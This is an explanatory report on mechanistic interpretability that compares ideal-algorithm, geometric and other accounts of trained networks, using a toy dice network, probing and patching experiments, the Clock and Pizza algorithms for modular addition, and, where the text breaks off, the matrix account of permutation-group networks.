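# What kinds of explanation fit the solutions that trained neural networks find

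## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the program's layout and supply examples of a task, and an automatic procedure, called training, adjusts the numbers. The trained network may do the task very well even though nobody knows the steps it uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

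That definition assumes that the network contains an algorithm to translate. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, wrote that researchers who study the connections between neurons "can find meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, more cautiously call learned algorithms one way of thinking about what networks do internally. Researchers disagree about the form an explanation should take, and some would rather describe a trained network as a heap of small rules, a shape, or a very long list of parts.

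### A network small enough to picture

A simple example is a network that receives a throw of two dice and has to output whether the faces match. It has twelve input units, six for each die, so a throw of 5 and 3 switches on the fifth unit in one group and the third in the other. The inputs feed six hidden units, which feed a single output unit. Every connection has a number called its weight. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming signal by the connection's weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative, and this number is its activation. The output unit computes the same kind of weighted sum from the six activations, and a positive result counts as "match". Units at the same depth form a layer, and researchers often call a hidden unit a neuron. The network has 85 adjustable numbers, made up of its weights and constants.

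Training starts from random values. The training program feeds in a throw, compares the output with the right answer, works out which small change to each of the 85 numbers would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats this with another throw. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that this basic idea has stayed the same since the field began, while the largest networks have grown to trillions of weights. The procedure doesn't specify how to compare dice. A solution is the particular set of weights that training arrives at, together with the computation they carry out.

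Two invented networks solve the dice task in different ways. In the subtracting network, the activation of one hidden unit, U, is the first face minus the second when that number is positive, and zero otherwise. Another unit, V, does the same for the second face minus the first. The output is 0.5 − U − V, which is positive only when both units are zero. The other four units do nothing useful. In the table network, each of the six hidden units is active for only one double (one unit for 1–1, one for 2–2 and so on), and the output is their sum minus 0.5. Both networks give the right answer on all 36 throws.

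Language models are far larger but have similar parts. Most are transformers, an architecture that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each token's position. Attention blocks carry information from one position to another. Each contains several attention heads, and each head separately computes how much every position should draw on the others. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time and, like the dice network, have a layer of hidden units between input and output. A transformer alternates the two kinds of block many times, and training adjusts all the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token.

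### What, how, and in which parts

Someone who asks how the dice network works may want to know what it computes, what procedure it uses, or which units and weights carry out that procedure. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr separated these questions into three levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that approximate this solution. The implementation level concerns how a physical system realises them, which a neural network does through its units and weights. Marr's example was a cash register. The rules of arithmetic capture what shoppers expect of it, for instance that the order of the items does not affect the total, without specifying how the machine adds.

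The two dice networks are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defines algorithms as sets of steps that solve problems by manipulating data in a particular format. The two networks differ in format, since the subtracting network treats faces as quantities and the table network treats them as labels. The implementation can also vary, because U and V could be any two of the six hidden units.

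People who argue about a network without saying which level they mean can easily talk past each other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the dispute over whether different networks share a solution to this confusion. The middle level is also the hard one to describe. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, without interpreting the internals, a researcher can only call the lists of activations "the representations" and the whole calculation "the algorithm". Those labels apply to every network, so they don't explain how any of them works.

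Explanations also come in kinds that cut across Marr's levels. A mechanistic explanation says what the network's internal parts do and how they together produce the output. It relies on the philosophical notion of a mechanism, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, following Bechtel and Abrahamsen, define as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. A functional explanation says what the network computes and how it generalises to new inputs, without referring to its parts. A structural explanation describes how the solution is organised, for instance the geometry of its representations, its division into modules, or the way training formed it. For example, a plot of U against V for the subtracting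 network puts all 36 throws on two arms of an L, in order of how far apart the two dice values are. The same plot for the table network puts 30 of the throws on a single point.

### The ideal-algorithm view

According to the ideal-algorithm view, a trained network is a short, exact algorithm plus small errors that have no pattern of their own. In symbols,

f(x) = g(x) + r(x),

where f(x) is the network's output for the input x, g(x) is the algorithm's output, and r(x) is the residual, the part that the proposed explanation leaves out. For the subtracting network, g is "take 0.5 minus the size of the difference between the dice", and r is zero.

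Taken alone, the equation is empty. Any algorithm satisfies it for any network, because r can be whatever remains. The view becomes a claim that could be false only with conditions attached, and these four are the yardstick for all the networks discussed below:

1. Brevity: the algorithm is far shorter than the weights.
2. Correspondence: internal states of the network match the algorithm's variables, and altering such a state has the effect that altering the variable would have.
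3. A clean residual: what the algorithm leaves out is small and has no pattern that predicts errors.
4. Reach: the account holds on inputs that nobody used to find it.

An explanation can't be brief if there is no rule to find. Suppose coin tosses had decided which of the 36 throws count as a "match". Six hidden units can store any such list, with each unit handling one face of the first die and holding in its weights the second faces that match it. A researcher who reads this network correctly ends up with a list of 36 answers, which restates what the weights contain. But Furman argues in a forum comment that dead neurons and redundant structure can make a network's effective program far simpler than its number of weights suggests, as they do in the subtracting network with its four spare units. The number of weights is therefore a crude baseline for an explanation's length, and the work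 on formal proofs measures description length more carefully.

"Subtract, then check for zero" predicts the table network's answer on every throw, but it doesn't correspond to what happens inside the network. The throws 6–1 and 6–5 have differences of 5 and 1, yet they produce identical activations, all zero. The network therefore has no value for the difference that anyone could alter.

The residual is unclean if, for example, training leaves U's constant one too low, so that U becomes active only when the first die is higher by two or more. The network then gets 31 of 36 throws right, or 86 per cent. All five errors are throws in which the first die is higher by exactly one, so they are systematic rather than noise. Real models also make systematic errors. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97 per cent if the answer was 30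 and 17 per cent if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. "Counting plus noise" would describe that behaviour poorly. Ku and colleagues still find the ideal solution useful as a benchmark, since a system's departures from it show which behaviour an account at another level has to explain.

Reach fails if, for example, the training data always listed the higher die first, because U alone is then enough to get every training example right. The subtraction account holds for all 21 throws of that sort but fails for the 15 with the lower die first, such as 3–5, where U is zero and the output is "match".

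Few researchers hold the view this strictly. Griffiths and colleagues come near it when they argue that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar characterise the abstract problem, and that neural networks approximate those systems. But their claim is about the computational level, and it would still hold if the weights turned out to contain nothing like a grammar. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a forum essay, is closer to the strict version. It sets the goal of understanding networks fully through ever simpler and rigorously faithful circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Even Chris Olah, a founder of this approach and the first author of *Zoom In*, has said that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something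 Grown*. If he is right, the residual may be large, and nobody could check it for patterns.

This report considers six alternatives. On the local-rules view, a solution is a collection of heuristics, each of which works for a limited range of inputs and adds some evidence for or against certain outputs. A geometric explanation describes the curves and surfaces along which the network arranges quantities, and what later layers do to them. In an October 2026 essay that *I Can See Everything* excerpts at length, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues for legible units. He holds that most neurons have one main job and that a network's own parts are its explanation, however many there are. A behavioural explanation maps what the network gets right and wrong without examining its internals. A historical explanation accounts for the solution through the data and training process that produced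 it. A formal explanation for machines is a proof about the network that a computer can check, whether or not a person could follow it.

### What probes, ablation and patching can establish

All these views appeal to the same few experiments. The working subtracting network can illustrate what those experiments establish. Suppose one of its spare units, W, has an activation equal to the number on the first die, but its connection to the output has weight zero. A researcher who knows none of this wants to find out how the network works.

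She might begin with a probe, a small model that she trains to read a chosen property from the activations. A probe for the difference between the dice succeeds perfectly, because U minus V is that difference. A probe for the first die's face also succeeds perfectly, because of W. These results show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, and the network plainly does not use W. Sharkey and colleagues make the general point that probes detect correlations, which need not be causal. A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. These produce candidate features without starting from a list of concepts. Many researchers adopted them on the hypothesis of superposition, that networks store more features than they have neurons.

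Ablation means removing a part, or replacing its output with a constant, to see what changes. Removing W changes none of the answers, so the network doesn't need it. Setting U to zero makes the network output "match" on all 15 throws in which the first die is higher, so U seems to detect a higher first die. But many researchers prefer to insert a part's average activation, which for U over the 36 throws is about 0.97. With that value, the network gets those 15 throws right and the six doubles wrong, as if U recognised doubles. Both experiments show that U matters, but neither shows what it represents. U also never equals 0.97 on a real throw. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this kind of worry as a reason to avoid both zeros and averages, because they take a model too far from the activations it could actually have.

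Ablation can also miss a part that matters. If U had an exact twin, removing either one would change nothing for the throw 6–4, because the other would still signal a difference of two. Language models have a similar kind of redundancy. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup attention heads that become active when researchers disable another head, and cites a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

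Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. The researcher runs the network on 4–4 and saves U, which is 0. She then runs it on 6–4, where U is 2, and overwrites U with the saved value. The output flips from "no match" to "match", so U causes the difference between these two throws. If she instead copies U from 6–1, where it is 5, the output falls from −1.5 to −4.5, as expected. This shift is the sort of evidence that correspondence needs, because a unit that only indicated "first die higher" would not have produced it.

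The choice of inputs determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the original prompt locates the parts that deal with language. Patching does not reveal the parts that deal with what the two prompts have in common. In the dice network, a researcher who patches only between doubles and throws with a higher first die will always find U and never find V.

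The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from an intact run into a disturbed one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Take the network with the twins, and let the behaviour be the output "match" on 4–4. Copying in either twin's value from 6–4 breaks the behaviour, so each twin's zero is necessary. Restoring one twin's zero in 6–4 does not bring "match" back, so neither zero is sufficient on its own. Researchers who run only one of the two tests can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same unit, depending on which test they choose.

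*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the evidence for a circuit strong only if it shows four results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search. The replacement tests faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation, run in place of the network, reproduces what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues mention an image recognition case in which researchers replaced the parts of a curve detector with simple handmade ones.

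How much such a test proves depends on what gets replaced. Replacing the whole network with a two-line program that subtracts and checks for zero reproduces all 36 answers for both the subtracting network and the table network. If the researcher replaces only U and V with a difference she has computed herself, the subtracting network still works, but the table network has no place to insert that number. The theory of causal abstraction makes this kind of matching precise. Even a perfect score may fit several candidate explanations. The notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a 2026 song about interpretability methods, point out that a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations without error still does not determine a unique set of features.

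## Networks that add modulo a prime number

Small networks that do modular addition are the best evidence for the ideal-algorithm view. Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p, so 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. Hours on a clock add the same way modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. All the answers fit in a table with p rows and p columns, where each row is the previous row shifted by one place.

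### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add modulo 113. It had one attention block with four heads and one MLP block with 512 neurons, about 226,000 weights in total. For each pair of numbers, it produced 113 scores, called logits, one per possible answer, and its answer was the one with the highest logit. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and used weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step.

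The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on unseen pairs for thousands of passes through the training data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues trace the first report to Alethea Power and colleagues, who observed it in 2022 in two-layer transformers on several algorithmic tasks.

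A memorised table of some 3,800 answers would explain the network's early behaviour but not its later behaviour, because the table contains nothing about the other 8,900 pairs. The network must have started using some rule, and Nanda and colleagues set out to find it.

### The Clock algorithm

The rule they found turns addition into rotation. They call it Fourier multiplication, but most later work uses the name that Zhong, Liu and colleagues gave it in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), the Clock algorithm. It starts by placing the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle. A whole number k, the frequency, fixes how many times the sequence goes round before it gets back to 0. Writing w for 2πk/p, the number a sits at the angle wa, which has the coordinates

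(cos wa, sin wa).

Because p is prime, every k from 1 to p − 1 gives each number its own place on the circle, but the order depends on k. For p = 7 and k = 2, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3.

The next step adds the two angles. The network has only coordinates to work with, so it needs the schoolbook identities

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

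Adding the angles automatically takes the remainder, because angles that differ by 360 degrees are the same point on the circle. For p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers 5 and 4 are at about 257 and 206 degrees. These angles add up to 463 degrees, which is the same point as 103 degrees, the position of the number 2.

The network still has to turn this point into an answer. For each candidate c it computes

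cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc.

This is a plain weighted sum of the two values from the previous step, so the output weights can do it. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Adding up the results for several frequencies gives

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The network adds scores from several frequencies because a single frequency separates the answers poorly. With p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the highest score for a wrong answer is 0.62. With p = 113, the highest wrong score for any single frequency is 0.998, so even a small error could change which answer scores highest. Adding frequencies widens the gap because their waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. With p = 7 and the three frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. For a wrong answer,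 the cosines for k = 0 to 6 add up to zero. The term for k = 0 is 1, so the other six add up to −1. Those six form three equal pairs, and the three frequencies include one cosine from each pair, so they add up to −0.5.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed periodic patterns throughout the network. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and an arbitrary list of 113 numbers would need waves at all 56 available frequencies. In the embedding, which assigns a vector to each input number, only six frequencies had waves of appreciable size. Later parts of the network made significant use of five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are called the key frequencies.

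The map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits was just as regular. It contains 57,856 numbers, but ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced it with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. Nanda and colleagues then examined the neurons' activations along the ten matching directions and found the values cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) that the algorithm requires. These values explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance along those directions. The full score formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

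Nanda and colleagues used ablation to test whether the regularity in the weights was a by-product of something else. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss, which is higher when the network assigns less probability to the right answers. Removing any other frequency did not raise it, and removing everything except the key frequencies cut it by 70 per cent. Conversely, removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

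The 70 per cent fall in loss is what the ideal-algorithm view predicts. On this view, the network is a slightly flawed copy of the algorithm, so removing the leftovers improves it. But the improvement is small in absolute terms. The typical probability the network gave to the right answer rose from about 0.99999976 to about 0.99999993. The neurons also don't all fit equally well. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in waves of one frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. The other 79 were left unchanged in that test.

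This is a strong result by the four conditions for the ideal-algorithm view. Five frequencies and a formula describe what 226,000 weights compute, which supports Furman's point that redundancy can make a network's effective program much shorter than its weights. The network's internal values match the algorithm's variables, and what the algorithm leaves unexplained looks like noise. The account also holds on pairs the network wasn't trained on, although there is little further reach to test because the network has no input for 113 or any larger number.

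### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the final algorithm to look for its beginnings in earlier versions of the same network. They tracked two progress measures, which change smoothly while accuracy stays flat. Restricted loss is the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the algorithm was forming while test accuracy was still very poor. Test accuracy jumped after that, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

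*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, reports that researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely in grokking. It also describes an explanation of grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit. Both fit the training data, but they differ in how efficiently they do so under weight decay. This explanation gained some support when experiments confirmed new effects it had predicted, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay.

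He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove that in a simplified network the frequencies compete inside each neuron from the start of training. The frequency that wins is the one whose random starting values are largest and best aligned between input and output. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies small MLPs trained with so many false answers that they never generalise. The trained networks reached only 0.40 per cent accuracy, but idealised networks built from the positions of the waves in their weights reached 95.8 per cent. It concludes that grokking "sharpens" an algorithm that is already present. That may be too strong, because the researchers supplied the clean waveform and took only its settings from the trained network. Still, the rebuilt network could work only if those settings lined up correctly, and memorisation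 alone does not explain why they would.

It is less clear why training settles on waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find a solution just because it exists, and that a theory that starts by breaking the weights down into waves already assumes that waves matter.

### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm has to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one position by a strength that can depend on another. Zhong and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on addition modulo 59, and another whose attention strengths were all constant, so it could only add the vectors for a and b before the MLP block. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

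The second network used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which works out as

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The second factor points in a direction that depends only on the sum. The first scales the vector and can also flip it to the opposite side of the centre. For example, with k = 1, the midpoints for pairs that add up to 0 modulo 7 all lie on the horizontal axis, which passes through the centre. The midpoint is at 1 for 0 and 0, 0.62 for 1 and 6, −0.22 for 2 and 5, and −0.90 for 3 and 4. Each of the other answers has its own line through the centre, and the areas closest to each line form a pair of opposite slices, like those of a pizza.

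To read off the slice, the network has to treat the two ends of a line as the same. Doubling the angle does this, because directions that differ by 180 degrees then differ by 360. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two hidden units that cut off negative inputs can compute an absolute value between them. The resulting score is

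score(c) = sum over k of |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The extra factor weakens the signal when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. For 5 + 2 modulo 7, where a − b = 3, the factors for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.22, 0.90 and 0.62. The correct answer's score falls from 3 to about 1.75.

| Steps between candidate and right answer | k = 1 alone | Clock, k = 1, 2, 3 | Pizza, k = 1, 2, 3, a − b = 3 |
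|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.5 | −0.62 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.5 | −0.47 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.5 | 0.22 |

The right answer still comes out highest, by a margin of 1.52 instead of 3.5. Using several frequencies helps in a second way here, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. For 4 + 3, where the two numbers differ by 1, the same three factors appear in a different order (0.90, 0.62 and 0.22).

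### Telling the two apart

Both algorithms answer every sum correctly, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues devised two tests that can. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares the effect on a logit of nudging the vector for a with that of nudging the vector for b. Pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so equal nudges have equal effects. In Clock, the effect of nudging one vector depends on the value of the other, so the two effects usually differ. The network with constant attention scored 99.37 per cent on symmetry, and the ordinary one scored 33.36 per cent.

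The second test measures how much the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It should depend heavily on this difference under Pizza but not under Clock. The measure, called distance irrelevance, is the average variation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation over all pairs. A low value suggests Pizza. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

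Zhong and colleagues also cut the networks down to single circles. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the two inputs. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent. The errors of one circle are thus systematic, and the full network can still add accurately because its other circles fail on different pairs of inputs.

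Which algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found that the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the proportion of ordinary attention increased. In wider networks the change came at a higher proportion, presumably because extra width helps the MLP block more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary seem to run both algorithms at once, on different circles.

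Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Others had lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. These figures show that the textbook example was selected from much more varied results. Anyone who learned about modular addition only from the first network would have thought that training leads to the Clock. The figures don't show that most networks do something alien, because the threshold for a clean circle was strict and many of the runs used unusual mixtures of attention.

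### The MLP block as numerical integration

Neither paper explained how the neurons do their part of the computation. Zhong and colleagues had only confirmed, by running every input, that the MLP block doubles the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found the method by looking at how far each neuron's wave is shifted (its phase).

In their constant-attention network, almost every neuron worked mainly at one frequency. If the wave in a neuron's input weights had phase φ, the wave in its output weights had a phase very close to 2φ. Suppose there were a neuron for every possible φ. Each would take a wave in a + b, cut off the negative part (the operation ReLU), and pass the rest on to the logit for c. Their total would be an integral with an exact value:

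∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos w(a+b−c), for φ from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the weights set the rectangles' widths.

On this account, the error of a finite sum explains much of the residual. Yip and colleagues measured that error at 3 to 5 per cent for the four key frequencies of their main network. Without running every input, they could prove only that it stays below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. The error comes from the gaps between the phases, which are far from even. For one frequency, the average gap was 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049.

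Another part of the residual had a pattern of its own. Although the network looked like a Pizza network, the Clock formula fitted its logits better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. (R² is the share of the variation that a formula captures.) The discrepancy came from weak secondary waves in the neurons, almost always at twice the main frequency. Yip and colleagues derived their contribution, which is proportional to

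−cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c).

When the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, cos w(a−b) is close to −1, so this term supports the right answer where Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had already seen such companion circles but thought them unimportant for the final predictions, because the main circles alone reached 99.7 per cent accuracy. Both findings can be right, since the companions change few answers but noticeably raise the network's confidence on the difficult pairs.

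This matters for the condition of a clean residual, because a researcher who stopped at "Pizza plus noise" would have discarded a correction with a clear function. The explanation could include that correction, but it would be longer. The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Among those 100, the phase doubling held closely at all key frequencies in 78 networks, and the phases were roughly evenly spread in 54.

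He and colleagues give a similar account of a simpler network, which adds modulo 23 with 512 neurons and uses all 11 frequencies. They describe the neurons as voters whose individual errors cancel, leaving approximately a "flawed indicator function", a score that doesn't quite single out the right answer. The flaw is easy to derive if the hidden units square their input. Squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b gives the wanted product, but also the square of each wave. After the votes are added up, the score has its full peak at a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 2 modulo 7 with all three frequencies, the right answer still scores highest, at 2.5, while the false peaks at 3 and 4 score 0.75 and all other candidates score −1.

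### One template for the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that there is a single ideal algorithm to find, even though networks can learn a Clock, a Pizza or a mixture. It describes these variants as versions of one template, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. The exact theorem doesn't help with addition modulo a prime such as 7, because a prime has no smaller factors to divide by except 1.

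Waves of different frequencies can do something similar without factors. A neuron of frequency k is active for numbers that lie on one arc of that frequency's circle. Suppose the right answer modulo 7 is 0. At frequency 1, the arc around 0 contains 6, 0 and 1. At frequency 2 it contains 3, 0 and 4, and at frequency 3 it contains 2, 0 and 5. Only 0 is on all three arcs. The paper proves that the network can keep its output for the right answer well above the others using randomly chosen frequencies whose number is proportional to the logarithm of p. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically with p.

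The evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and both prime and composite moduli. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy intact in many settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed product terms. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders, as expected if the template is right.

A template this general does not specify whether a network multiplies two vectors or averages them, but Zhong and colleagues' tests show that this difference is real and affects the logits. Predicting which sums will get the weakest scores requires the more detailed account. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that averaging is linear in the two vectors, while the Clock's angle sum is not. The theory also leaves one result unexplained. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding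 learns all the available frequencies, but adding an embedding or another layer cuts them to a handful. The paper says that nobody knows why, and that the network may be learning something that everyone has missed.

The waves also appear outside this setup. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that had to produce a picture of the sum of two pictured numbers. However, in the part of the work that established the mechanism, each number had only one picture, so the task was close to the original. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that a full language model does arithmetic with a single base-10 mechanism that also handles months and weekdays.

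### Deep learning as a search for programs

In January 2026 Furman used grokking as a lead example for the broader claim that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis. Program synthesis is a search for a program that explains the data. Furman uses "program" to mean any solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones, but no computer can carry it out. Furman hypothesizes that training finds similar solutions by a different method.

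The argument from grokking is that a memorised table and the trigonometric algorithm fit the training data equally well, so something besides the data must have favoured the algorithm. Furman also cites the circuits that Olah and colleagues found in an image network, and notes that the number of parameters needed to approximate arbitrary smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Practical networks succeed with far fewer parameters, so the tasks they learn must have some special structure, and composition from small parts is a natural candidate. Furman calls the case studies an existence proof but concedes that such clean results are very rare.

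Modular addition convincingly shows that a trained network can learn an algorithm instead of memorising a table. It is weaker evidence that training favours short programs in general, because researchers added weight decay, which penalises large weights regardless of program length. The network learned the algorithm because it happened to need smaller weights than the memorised table. Small weights and a short program go together on a task this regular, but they might not on a task with many exceptions, and experiments on modular addition can't test that.

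The definition of a program is also hard to apply here. Furman allows continuous values but requires separate pieces. In Yip and colleagues' account, the neurons of one frequency are samples from a continuous range of phases, and no single neuron performs a step of its own. "Integrate over φ" could count as a single step, but that piece would have more than a hundred inputs, so the limit on inputs would not constrain anything. The trained network looks more like an analogue device that approximates a formula. This fits the ideal-algorithm view, which needs only a short and exact g(x), better than the idea that networks are built like software.

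Furman answers the objection that most networks look messy by pointing out that neuroscientists' methods fail on the chip of an old games console, which certainly runs programs. A failure to find a program may therefore only mean that researchers are looking at the wrong level. Work on modular arithmetic gives this some support. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime reported that they use all frequencies with no clear sparse pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) re-examined the task using waves suited to multiplication. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. After relabelling by exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and a Clock can do it. The networks may have looked messy only because the earlier studies used the wrong waves. Furman's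 reply works in this case because researchers found a suitable description and could test it. Without such a description, the claim that there is a program at some other level is compatible with any result.

Composition requires a task with more than one step. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a two-layer transformer must look up the values assigned to two variables and then add them modulo a number. The attention heads fetch the values and pass them to an MLP block, which adds them. This is closer to a program in Furman's sense, because one part's output is another's input. But the researchers built the task from exactly those two steps and left out the first layer's MLP block, so the network had few other ways to divide up the work.

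## Networks that multiply permutations, and the problem of rival explanations

The Clock and Pizza algorithms describe networks that differ from each other. The case is harder when researchers study networks of the same design, trained on the same task, and arrive at different algorithms. This happened with networks that learn to combine permutations, and careful experiments on both sides did not settle the disagreement.

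### Shuffling three cards

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Three cards in a row, A, B and C, have six permutations, counting the one that moves nothing. Composing two permutations means doing one and then the other, and the result is always one of the same six. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then into BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB. So the order matters, unlike in addition.

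Mathematicians call such a collection a group, meaning a set of elements with a rule for combining them, in which every element has another that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p. The permutation experiments mostly use S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, whose multiplication table has 14,400 entries. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on a random 40 per cent of the entries and has to fill in the other 8,640. Every permutation in the test also appears in training, but in different combinations, so the network has to learn how permutations combine.

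The networks in the dispute have one hidden layer. They turn each of the two permutations into a vector, add the contributions of both in each hidden neuron, set negative sums to zero, and produce 120 logits. Like the modular addition networks, they memorise first and generalise much later.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and a group representation assigns a square matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For the three cards, imagine them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation then rotates or reflects the triangle, and a 2×2 matrix describes the movement. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

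1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the composed permutation.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

If c is the right answer, undoing it returns the triangle to its original position, and the trace is 2. If c is wrong, the trace is 0 when the error is a reflection and −1 when it is a third of a turn. When the group is addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the recipe becomes the Clock.

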